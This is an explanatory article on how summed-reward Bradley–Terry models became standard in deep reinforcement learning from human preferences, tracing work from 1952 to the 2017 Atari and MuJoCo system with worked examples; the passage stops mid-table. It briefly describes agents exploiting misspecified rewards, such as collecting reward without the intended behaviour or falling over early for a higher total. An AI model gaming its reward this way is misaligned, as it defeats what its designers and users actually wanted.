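# How summed-reward Bradley–Terry models became the default in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

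## What does it mean to score a clip by adding up predicted rewards?

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a program to act when nobody can specify good behaviour in code. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict a reward, a number for each moment of behaviour, and the program learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Since 2017, nearly everyone has linked the choices to the rewards by adding up the predicted rewards in each clip and assuming that people are more likely to pick the clip with the larger sum. This rule combines the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952, with reinforcement learning's usual practice of summing rewards over time.

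### Agents, returns and clips

Reinforcement learning is the study of how programs learn by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, which may show only part of the environment's state, and responds with an action. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, which here usually covers a whole episode from start to finish.

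After each step the environment also gives a reward, a single number, and the total over the episode is the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the field, describes the agent's goal as maximising the return, and distinguishes a plain sum from a discounted one. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

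Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. If the room is in that range for 60 steps of a 100-step episode, the undiscounted return is 60.

Ten consecutive steps from that episode make a segment, which a person would see as a short video clip. The segment's partial return is the total reward inside it, ignoring what came before and after. Suppose that in one clip the heater is on and the room warms from 60 to 66 degrees, while in another the heater is off and the room cools from 60 to 56. Neither room reaches the band, so both partial returns are 0, although most people would say that only the first thermostat is doing its job. *SP3O* (2026) raises the same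 problem for tasks with a place to reach, where people would usually prefer the clip that ends nearer the goal even if both clips have equal partial returns.

### Why learn a reward from comparisons

The thermostat's reward takes one line of code, but the rewards for most things people want from a robot can't be written so simply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the summed formula, gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough version tends to produce behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anybody wanted.

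Demonstrations are hard to give for a machine with many joints and a nonhuman body. A person also cannot give every reward live, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, the person judges a small sample of the behaviour, and a reward model, a neural network fitted to those judgments, supplies the reward for the rest. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

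### The Bradley–Terry rule

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry were not thinking about agents in 1952. Their problem was how to work out the strength of each item in a set from the results of many contests between pairs. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model back further still, to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Every item i gets a positive strength π(i), and

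P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. It is often more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, the score s(i), which can be any number, positive or negative. The rule then becomes

P(i beats j) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j))) = σ(s(i) − s(j)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding the same constant to every score, as Lambert notes, leaves every probability where it was.

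Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen ways to derive this curve. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1955 that odds should multiply, so if i beats j at two to one and j beats k at three to one, i should beat k at six to one. That requirement is enough to imply the Bradley–Terry form. The curve can also be derived from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 Choice Axiom, which implies that the ratio between the chances of picking two options does not depend on what other options are available.

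Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as the Luce–Shepard choice rule, a standard model of choice in psychology and economics, applied to pairs of clips. Under that rule, the chance of choosing an option grows with the exponential of its value. They also compare the formula to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

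### From items to clips

The Bradley–Terry rule needs one score per item, and a clip does not come with one. What the reward model produces is a prediction r̂ for each step, which depends on the observation and the action at that step. The summed-reward model takes the clip's score to be the sum of those predictions. For a clip A of k steps,

S(A) = r̂(A, 1) + r̂(A, 2) + … + r̂(A, k),

and for two clips A and B,

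P(A preferred to B) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))) = σ(S(A) − S(B)).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this assumption in nearly all the recent work they surveyed. Since then, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *SP3O* have both reported that most methods still make it.

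Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's parameters so that these probabilities agree with the recorded choices. Each preference label consists of two numbers, μ(A) and μ(B). If the person chose A they are 1 and 0, if the person chose B they are 0 and 1, and for a tie they are one half each. The loss for one comparison is the cross-entropy

loss = −μ(A) · log P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) · log P(B preferred to A).

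When there is a clear winner, one of the two terms vanishes and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Knox and colleagues observe that this loss is under-specified without a formula for P. With a different formula, the same loss fits a different theory of how people choose.

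### One comparison by hand

Suppose the reward model predicts 1, 0, 1 for the three steps of clip A and 0, 1, 0 for the three steps of clip B. The sums are 2 and 1, so

P(A preferred to B) = σ(2 − 1) = 0.731.

The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the person picks A and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the person picks B. The second loss is about four times as large because the model gave B a lower probability.

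Training adjusts each predicted reward to lower the loss, in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that prediction changes. Let D = S(A) − S(B). With A chosen, the loss is −log σ(D), and its derivative with respect to D is σ(D) − 1 = −0.269. Raising any one reward in A raises D by the same amount, and raising any one reward in B lowers D by the same amount. So the gradient is −0.269 at every step of A and +0.269 at every step of B.

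The middle step of A has a predicted reward of 0 but gets the same upward push as the two steps around it, and the middle step of B gets the same downward push as its neighbours even though it is the only step in B with a positive prediction. The person may have picked A for something that happened in its last half second, but the label doesn't record that.

Other predictions would have fitted the label equally well:

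| Predicted rewards, clip A | Predicted rewards, clip B | Sums | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| 5, −8, 5 | 1, −1, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| 11, 10, 11 | 10, 11, 10 | 32 and 31 | 0.731 |

An agent trained on these rows would learn different things, because it receives its reward one step at a time. The last row adds 10 to every step, which doesn't change any probability if both clips have the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the predictions to an average of zero before passing them to the agent.

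In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same ambiguity with five-step segments that have equal totals but different values at each step. Their model scores advantages, meaning how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average, but it also adds them up, so the problem remains. They attribute it to a mismatch between training and use, because the network learns to rank whole segments but is then used to score single steps for the policy. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) warns that a reward model that credits the wrong steps will not generalise beyond the clips people compared. Both papers propose a remedy, so neither is a neutral source on how much damage the ambiguity does in practice, but the arithmetic behind it is not in dispute.

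A reward model trained this way learns mostly through repetition which moments matter. Suppose that in the example every step with reward 1 shows event x and every step with reward 0 shows event y, so clip A runs x, y, x and clip B runs y, x, y. The network has to give x the same reward wherever it occurs. Because x occurs twice in A and once in B, its loss gradients sum to −0.269 − 0.269 + 0.269 = −0.269, and training raises its reward. The gradients for y sum to +0.269, so training lowers its reward. Across thousands of comparisons, events that appear more often in the winning clips gain reward and the others lose it. Whether the network treats two moments as the same event depends on its architecture and the data, not on the label.

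### Three assumptions in one formula

The summed-reward model looks like a single assumption and is really three. They can fail separately, so it helps to have names for them.

The *per-step assumption* is that each step has a reward that depends only on that step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) object in *Preference Transformer* that people watch a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they judge a later one. Christiano and colleagues had already relaxed the assumption in 2017 by letting the reward in Atari games depend on the preceding four observations, and they noted that it could depend on the entire history.

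The *equal-weight assumption* is that every step in a clip counts equally toward the sum, without discounting. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen in the clip, and that discounting, or estimating the person's own discount factor, would also have been reasonable. In the worked example, a discount factor of 0.9 would make the sums 1.81 and 0.9 and the probability 0.713, a small change over three steps. Kim and colleagues depart further from equal weighting because people are very sensitive to remarkable moments, and one crash may outweigh everything around it. Their formula gives each step a learned weight and lets its reward depend on everything earlier in the clip. It reduces to the standard formula when all the weights are 1 and the rewards don't depend on history.

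The *choice-noise assumption* is that the randomness in people's choices depends only on the difference between the two sums. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a version in which the perceived gap between two options is the true gap plus noise from a logistic distribution of fixed spread. The Bradley–Terry rule follows from this. The exact shape of the noise seems to matter little, since Hamilton and colleagues report that the rival model with bell-curve noise usually gives very similar fits.

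The stronger assumption is that the noise in a person's judgments has a fixed spread. Under it, a pair of clips with sums of 102 and 101 is exactly as hard to judge as a pair with sums of 2 and 1, and a person has about one chance in 22,000 of picking the worse clip when the sums differ by 10. Nobody is that reliable, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

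Bradley and Terry supply only the choice-noise assumption. Their model compares whole items, such as wines or chess players, and doesn't describe what happens inside them. The other two assumptions come from reinforcement learning's practice of adding up rewards into a return, here over the length of a clip. The Bradley–Terry rule also works without a sum over steps. In language-model training, as Lambert describes it, the reward model usually gives one score to an entire response. Knox and colleagues keep the rule for clips but replace the sum with regret, which measures how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones available.

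## What did researchers ask people to compare before 2017?

The work that the 2017 system built on most directly began with comparisons of whole trajectories. A robot performed its task from start to finish, and an expert said whether the performance was better than an earlier one. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at the Université Paris-Sud, developed this approach with a colleague in three papers between 2011 and 2014. In 2012, a group at Oregon State University introduced the idea of showing people two short runs instead, but did not learn a reward from them.

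### Ranking a robot's whole performance

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) asked an expert to watch a robot and say which of two performances was better. The Paris group wanted to train swarms of small robots with a method that needed only this judgement. The desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward a single robot should get, and an expert cannot demonstrate the behaviour because she cannot take the robot's place. Simulators take a lot of computation for large swarms, and they are inaccurate because cheap robots differ from one another.

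The method works in a loop. The robot runs a candidate policy for a fixed number of steps, and the expert ranks the run against the earlier ones. An algorithm estimates the return from all the rankings so far. The robot then tries variations on its policy, scores each by its estimated return plus a bonus for behaving unlike the policies already shown, and demonstrates the highest-scoring one to the expert.

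To fit its estimate, the algorithm needs each run represented as numbers, such as the weights of the policy's neural network. In the group's maze experiment, the algorithm was no faster with an estimate fitted to those weights than with no estimate. A small change in the weights can change the behaviour completely, for instance by making the robot turn left instead of right at the first obstacle.

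Akrour and his co-authors described a robot's behaviour using only its sensor readings and motor commands, so nobody had to tell the robot what a wall or a target is. The robot records these readings and commands at every step. If a new record is close to one already stored, it counts as the same *sensorimotor state*. Otherwise, it starts a new one. Each run is then represented by the fraction of time the robot spent in each state.

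The score of a run is a weighted sum of those fractions:

J(run) = w(1)·u(1) + w(2)·u(2) + … + w(n)·u(n),

where u(i) is the fraction of time in state i and w(i) is a weight learned from the rankings.

### A weighted histogram is an average reward

The formula contains no reward, but one appears after a line of algebra. The fraction u(i) is the number of steps in state i divided by the length H of the run. Grouping the terms by step instead of by state gives

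J(run) = (1/H) · [w(state at step 1) + … + w(state at step H)].

This is the average per-step reward, where each step's reward is the weight of the robot's state. Suppose a robot spends 60 of 100 steps on open floor, with weight 2, and 40 steps against a wall, with weight −1. The histogram gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Adding up the rewards for all the steps and dividing by 100 also gives 0.8.

Akrour and colleagues were aware of most of this. They point out that the weights assign a value to each state even though the expert judges only entire policies. They also distinguish these weights from the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward still to come from a state. A weight measures only how strongly time spent in that state counts in a policy's favour, relative to the policies shown so far, so it can fall later in training.

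The per-step and equal-weight assumptions of the summed-reward model were therefore already in use in 2011. The choice-noise assumption is missing, because the method gives no probability that the expert will prefer one run to another. It fits the weights with a ranking support vector machine, which looks for small weights that put the better run of each pair ahead by a margin of at least 1:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of all ξ), subject to J(better) − J(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0.

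The slack ξ is the amount by which a pair misses the margin, and C sets the price of missing it. Let D be the gap between the score of the preferred run and the score of the other. The two losses then compare as follows, with C set to 1:

| Gap D | Margin loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.313 |

Both losses push the preferred run's score up and the other's down. The margin loss stops doing this once the preferred run leads by 1, while the Bradley–Terry loss continues with a weakening push. As with clips of equal length, adding a constant to every weight changes no ranking, here because the fractions in a run add up to 1. Among weights that differ only by such a constant, the ½‖w‖² term selects the smallest.

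Whether a score is an average or a sum makes little difference when all runs have the same length H, since the sum is then H times the average, but it makes a large difference when lengths vary. If every step has a reward of −1, a run that finishes in 100 steps has a sum of −100 and a run that takes 1,000 steps has a sum of −1,000, but both average −1. A constant penalty per step therefore gives faster runs a higher score only when rewards are summed.

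### How few rankings were enough

In the maze experiment, a simulated robot with short-range infrared sensors had 2,000 steps to reach a zone at the far end. The task was hard because all places far from a wall looked the same to it. The robot reached the zone after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly, without learning an estimate. In a second experiment, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the estimate made learning about ten times faster.

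In every experiment up to 2012 that this section describes in detail, a program supplied the preferences. In the maze, for example, it preferred the run that came closer to the zone or reached it earlier. Later work calls such a program a synthetic teacher because it labels comparisons in a person's place, using a known measure of success.

The following year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) changed how the robot picks the next policy to demonstrate. The expert now says only whether the new run is better than the best one so far. This gives one bit of information per run, so the choice of run matters. Many sets of weights agree with any small number of rankings, and a candidate run may beat the current best under only some of them. For each set of weights, the algorithm takes the score of the better of the two runs. It then averages these scores and picks the candidate with the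 highest average. This favours runs that might be much better than the current best, because the current best is kept if they turn out worse.

Computing that average exactly is intractable, so the algorithm uses the support vector machine to find a single representative for each of the two groups of weights. It estimates how likely each group is from the machine's objective value.

The group tested APRIL on two standard problems. In *mountain car*, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top within 1,000 steps. The synthetic teacher preferred the attempt that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, came closer. In the *cancer treatment* problem, the policy sets a monthly drug dose for twelve months, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. The teacher preferred the treatment with the smaller sum of tumour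 size and toxicity at the end.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration and so starts with much more information. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in the second iteration on the cancer problem and after seven iterations on average in mountain car. APRIL caught up after 15 iterations on both, and they conclude that a couple of dozen rankings are enough for a competent policy. They also tried a general-purpose optimiser, which did not catch up on either problem.

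One teacher in these tests looked only at the final month, and the other at the arrival time or the closest approach, so neither added anything up over time. An additive score could still be learned from their judgments, probably because a good treatment reaches a state with little tumour and little toxicity and stays there, so treatments that end well also spend a long time in good states. That is a property of the tasks, and the tests give no reason to expect it elsewhere. In mountain car, the run stops at the top, so the goal never appears in the histogram. Akrour and his co-authors say this makes the problem harder for inverse reinforcement learning, which would need to give every other state a negative weight.

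The group also saw a weakness in judging whole runs. They noted in 2011, and again in 2012, that the expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run. They proposed to treat a run as a collection of fragments and learn which few were responsible for the ranking, rather than use a sum.

### A noise model for whole runs

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues kept the whole runs and the weighted score but replaced the margin with an account of the expert's mistakes. They describe two usual ways to do this. One adds bell-curve noise to the difference between the scores, and the other uses the Luce–Shepard rule, which for a pair of options is the Bradley–Terry formula. They chose neither. In their model the expert has a threshold δ, and the probability that she prefers run A depends on the gap z = J(A) − J(B):

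- P = 0 if z < −δ,
- P = (δ + z) / 2δ if z lies between −δ and δ,
- P = 1 if z > δ.

With δ = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.75 and a gap of 2 gives certainty, whereas the logistic curve gives 0.62 and 0.88. The threshold δ is unknown, so the algorithm treats every value between 0 and an upper limit M as equally likely. The model is attractive because M is in the same units as the score, and the expert never errs when the gap exceeds M. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, however large the gap.

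The experiments showed why an estimate of the expert's reliability matters. In a 25-cell grid world, the group separately varied how error-prone the synthetic teacher was and how error-prone the algorithm assumed it to be. When the algorithm assumed the teacher was less reliable than it was, the teacher made more mistakes, because the algorithm learned more slowly and so kept showing it poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

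This paper also turned a score for whole runs into a reward for an agent. In its cart-pole task, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright, it placed nine bell-shaped features over the possible angles and speeds of the pole and described each run by the discounted sum of each feature along it. The weighted score of a run was then exactly a discounted sum of per-step rewards, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the agent. The teacher preferred the longer run, and two comparisons were enough on average. The feature nearest the balanced position received the highest weight.

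The same algorithm failed on a harder task, riding a bicycle, when given the learned score. The authors attribute this to errors in its estimates of future reward, and used a black-box optimiser for that task instead.

### Short runs from the same start

Meanwhile, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked for a smaller judgment in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). The expert sees two short runs that begin in the same state and says which is more like the behaviour she wants. According to the paper's text, each run lasted 10 steps in every task except the bicycle, where it lasted 300, though a figure caption gives 20 for the cart-pole. Those 300 steps are only a few seconds of riding, and the full bicycle task lasts 30,000 steps.

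Wilson and his co-authors objected to comparing whole runs because of what the expert would have to know. In the Paris group's method, they wrote, the expert expresses preferences over how much time a policy spends in each state, and has to know how well the demonstrated policies perform. A run has to be long enough to give a fair picture of those times. Without that requirement, the expert can judge a snippet, which they thought was intuitive and manageable. This is plausible, but they offered no experiment with people to support it.

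A snippet doesn't show how the task turned out, so the expert needs some other standard. Wilson and his co-authors assumed a hidden *target policy*, the one the expert has in mind. A short run is good if it stays close to what the target policy would have done from the same start. For each step, the model measures the distance between the run's state and the target's state, adds the distance between their actions, and sums over the run:

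d(run) = expected value of the sum, over all steps, of ‖s − s*‖ + ‖a − a*‖,

where s and a are the run's state and action and the starred versions are the target's. The probability that the expert prefers run A to run B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and σ sets the amount of noise. This is a *probit* model, Bradley–Terry's rival with bell-curve noise.

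The two thermostat clips from the previous section, which both have a partial return of 0, show how Wilson's rule differs from adding up rewards. A sensible target policy would turn the heater on. The clip that warms from 60 to 66 degrees matches that policy, so its distance is about zero. If the temperatures change evenly over ten steps, the clip that cools from 60 to 56 falls one degree further behind the target at each step, and the temperature gaps alone sum to 55. Wilson's rule therefore picks the warming clip with near certainty. In this respect it is closer to the regret that Knox and colleagues later used instead of the sum than to the sum itself, although it measures distance in states and actions rather than in expected return.

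The score is an equally weighted sum over steps, but it doesn't satisfy the per-step assumption, because the penalty for a state depends on where the target policy would be by that step, which depends on where the run began. For example, 66 degrees is the right room temperature after ten steps of heating from 60, but the wrong one after ten steps from 69. No fixed table of rewards for states and actions reproduces this score, and the method doesn't need one. It uses random sampling to find directly the policies that best explain the answers, and keeps the most probable policy it has drawn.

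The method learned the target policy in all four test tasks. Choosing the pairs carefully helped most in mountain car, where 50 well-chosen comparisons did as well as more than 500 random ones. It made almost no difference in the bicycle task. Most bicycle positions lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, so runs started only from positions close to balance, where random pairs already separated good policies from bad ones.

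A program generated the labels by measuring distances to a hand-designed target policy and choosing labels with random error, using the same formula that the learner assumed. The results therefore show that the method can recover a policy when its assumptions about the expert are true, but not whether they are true of real people. Christiano and colleagues made this criticism in 2017 and doubted that the method would work with real human feedback.

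In 2014 Akrour and colleagues in Paris objected that short runs are only useful if somebody can pick interesting starting states, which takes knowledge of the task. They conceded that their own long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely, but reported needing fewer comparisons, about 2 instead of 15 for the cart-pole and 15 instead of 20 for the bicycle. Those counts don't include the time spent watching. A policy that keeps the bicycle upright for the full 30,000 steps produces a demonstration a hundred times as long as Wilson's, several minutes of riding instead of a few seconds.

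### Where else the exponential of a sum appeared

Neither group used the formula that became standard, with a sum of rewards inside an exponential. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already used it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), but with a different kind of data. They used the routes drivers take to infer what drivers care about. They scored a path by adding up a reward for each road segment and turn, where the reward was a weighted sum of features such as road type and speed.

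Many different sets of route probabilities fit the same observed driving. Ziebart and his co-authors chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond matching the average features of the observed routes. When the outcome of every action is certain, that requirement leads to

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the same for every path with the same start and destination. Now take two such paths, A and B, and suppose that the driver took one of them. Z cancels, and the chance that it was A is

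exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

which is the summed-reward model exactly, with whole paths in place of clips.

However, Ziebart uses the formula for the probability that a driver takes a route, while the 2017 paper uses it for the probability that a viewer prefers a clip. When the environment is random, Ziebart's version needs an extra factor for how likely the environment was to produce each path. That factor doesn't belong in a model of preference, because people may well prefer a lucky run.

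Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for a model that treats each turn separately. The turn-by-turn model also gives equally good routes different probabilities. If there are three such routes and two share their first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the other 50%. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third because it scores whole routes and normalises once.

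The maximum-entropy model is better described as a precedent for the 2017 formula than as its source. It gives the same expression through a different derivation, but Christiano and his co-authors credit Bradley and Terry, as well as Luce and Shepard, when they introduce the formula.

In a second case, from robotics, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned a reward for simulated driving from comparisons between trajectories (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, July 2017). They chose comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to say how much reward it deserves.

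The reward is a weighted combination of hand-made features, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. It designs each pair of trajectories to rule out as much of that distribution as possible, whichever answer the person gives. The group reported faster convergence than with methods that don't choose or design their questions, and ran a study with real people.

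They model the answer as the logistic function of the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, which is again a Bradley–Terry model. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, later used it to model how air taxis land. Their expert compared two policies, each shown as a set of landings from the same starting points, and each policy's score was the average reward over its set. They warn that the choice of how to score a set of trajectories, which the logistic function leaves open, can significantly affect performance.

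### What the 2017 system took from each

Katz and colleagues divide these methods by what they learn from the answers. Wilson's method learns a policy directly, while Sadigh's first learns a reward or utility. This usually involves fewer unknowns and makes it easier to build in prior knowledge, but the reward must then be turned into a policy. Weiwei Cheng and co-authors took a third approach in 2011, ranking actions. They tried each action in a state, let the current policy finish the episode, and compared the results. Wilson and his co-authors point out that this method had no human expert and relied on a known reward.

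Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on learning from ratings or rankings, the last by Christian Wirth and others in 2016, and say that two of these lines of work shaped their own. They took the basic approach, training an agent on a learned reward, from the Paris group's 2012 and 2014 papers. Their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's use of short runs, but the runs need not start from the same state, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the environment to any state.

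Christiano and his co-authors describe the earlier rewards as linear in hand-coded features. That is true of the cart-pole task, which used nine bell curves as features, but not of APRIL, where the robot built its sensorimotor states from its own data. Christiano and his co-authors replaced the weighted features with a deep network and used human labels on tasks far larger than any in the table.

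| Work | Compared | Start states | Fitted quantity | Noise model | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | A new whole run against earlier runs | Fixed in the maze, random for the two robots | Weights on sensorimotor states; score is the average over the run | None; ranking margin with slack | Program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 (APRIL) | A new whole run against the best so far | Fixed | As in 2011 | None; ranking margin with slack | Program |
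| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short runs, mostly 10 steps, 300 for the bicycle | The same for both runs | A policy; score is the summed distance to a target policy | Probit | Program using the model's own formula |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | A new whole run against the best so far | Fixed in the test on a humanoid robot | Weights on features of the run | Errors only below a threshold gap | Program, in the simulated tasks |
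| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips of one to two seconds | Generally different | A neural network's reward for each step; score is the sum over the clip | Logistic, plus a 10% chance of a random answer | Human contractors, with a synthetic teacher in separate runs |

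## How did the 2017 Atari and MuJoCo system learn from comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested their system on seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks. The agent plays the Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In the robotics tasks, it controls simple bodies in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed objects. The group hid each task's known reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance and to generate a synthetic teacher's comparisons.

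### Three processes side by side

The system has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A selection program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who compares them.
3. A training program fits the reward model to the comparisons.

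The agent sends clips to the person, the person's labels go to the reward model, and the agent gets the latest version of the reward model, all without any of the three waiting for the others. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and describes how he connected these parts in his code repository, *learning from human preferences*. Because clips are easy to produce, his agent discards new ones when the person is busy, but his program keeps every label.

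Because the reward model keeps training, the agent's reward changes as the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards. These methods run the current policy and make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. For Atari, the group used advantage actor-critic (A2C), running 16 copies of the game in parallel and training a critic to estimate how much reward to expect. For the simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy.

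Christiano et al. kept standard settings for both algorithms except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably. They adjusted it because TRPO relies on its small updates to keep the agent exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes.

### Closing the leaks

If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn what to do from the ending as well as from its reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed every ending that depended on the agent's behaviour. In most tasks they replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to discover through the labels, like the rest of the reward. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens, because a reward model could have used it to predict reward, and blacked out the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

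"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' rewards, because a viewer can't see torque in a video. This made the known reward a fairer stand-in for human judgment. But it also meant the experiments didn't test goals that include penalties for things a video doesn't show, and a real robot may well have such goals.

### Three networks and one reward

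The reward model is an ensemble of three neural networks whose outputs are averaged. Each network trains on its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The group held back 1/e of the labels (about 37%) to check each network for overfitting. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Before averaging, the system normalises each network's predictions to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. For the two three-step clips in the background example, one network might predict 1, 0, 1 for clip A and 0, 1, 0 for clip B, while another predicts 11, 10, 11 and 10, 11, 10. Both give A a 73.1% chance of being preferred. Normalising to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 turns both sets of predictions into 1, −1, 1 and −1, 1, −1, so neither network dominates the average.

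Normalising also discards the scale of the predicted rewards. A network that predicts 2, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 0 gives A an 88.1% chance, because the gap between the sums is 2 instead of 1, but its normalised rewards are the same. The scale reflects how reliably people choose the better clip. The agent doesn't need this information, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But the scale does affect how the learning algorithm behaves with a given learning rate and entropy bonus. The group used a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, which let them keep the Atari settings that worked with the real reward.

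Shifting the mean could have been more harmful, because if episodes could end early and most rewards became negative, a robot could earn a higher total reward by falling over at once. Removing early endings took away this incentive.

### Which clips to show, and when

To choose its questions, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network predicts how likely the person is to prefer the first clip of each pair, and the system keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the variance is 0.107, and a label would show which network was closest. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero and the system skips the pair, even though the predictions don't favour either clip.

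Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the learner, as Akrour's group tried to do in 2012, but left that to later work.

The labels arrive throughout training, fastest at the start. For the robots, 175 of the 700 labels compare clips of an untrained policy that acts at random. After that, the labeling rate falls in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it halves by frame 2 million and drops to a tenth of its starting value by frame 18 million. In Atari, 500 labels compare clips of the untrained policy, and the reward model trains on them for 200 passes before the agent starts learning. Without this pretraining, the agent might settle into a bad policy by following an untrained reward model.

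The early labels matter less as training goes on, because the reward model has to score situations that the random policy never reached. In Atari, the reward model therefore trains on only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it no longer uses the first 2,500.

### Careless answers, ties and "can't tell"

The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time changes the plain formula. A random answer favours each clip half the time, so the probability becomes

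P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · σ(S(A) − S(B)) + 0.05.

In the background example, where the sums are 2 and 1, the probability that the person picks A becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The loss rises from 0.313 to 0.345 if the person picks A, and falls from 1.313 to 1.231 if the person picks B. The probability always stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

The difference is small for a gap of 1 but grows with the gap. The table shows the push, meaning the size of the gradient on each predicted reward, when the person picks the clip with the lower sum.

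| Gap between sums | P(higher clip), plain | P(higher clip), with 10% random answers | Push, plain | Push, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.953 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.993 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

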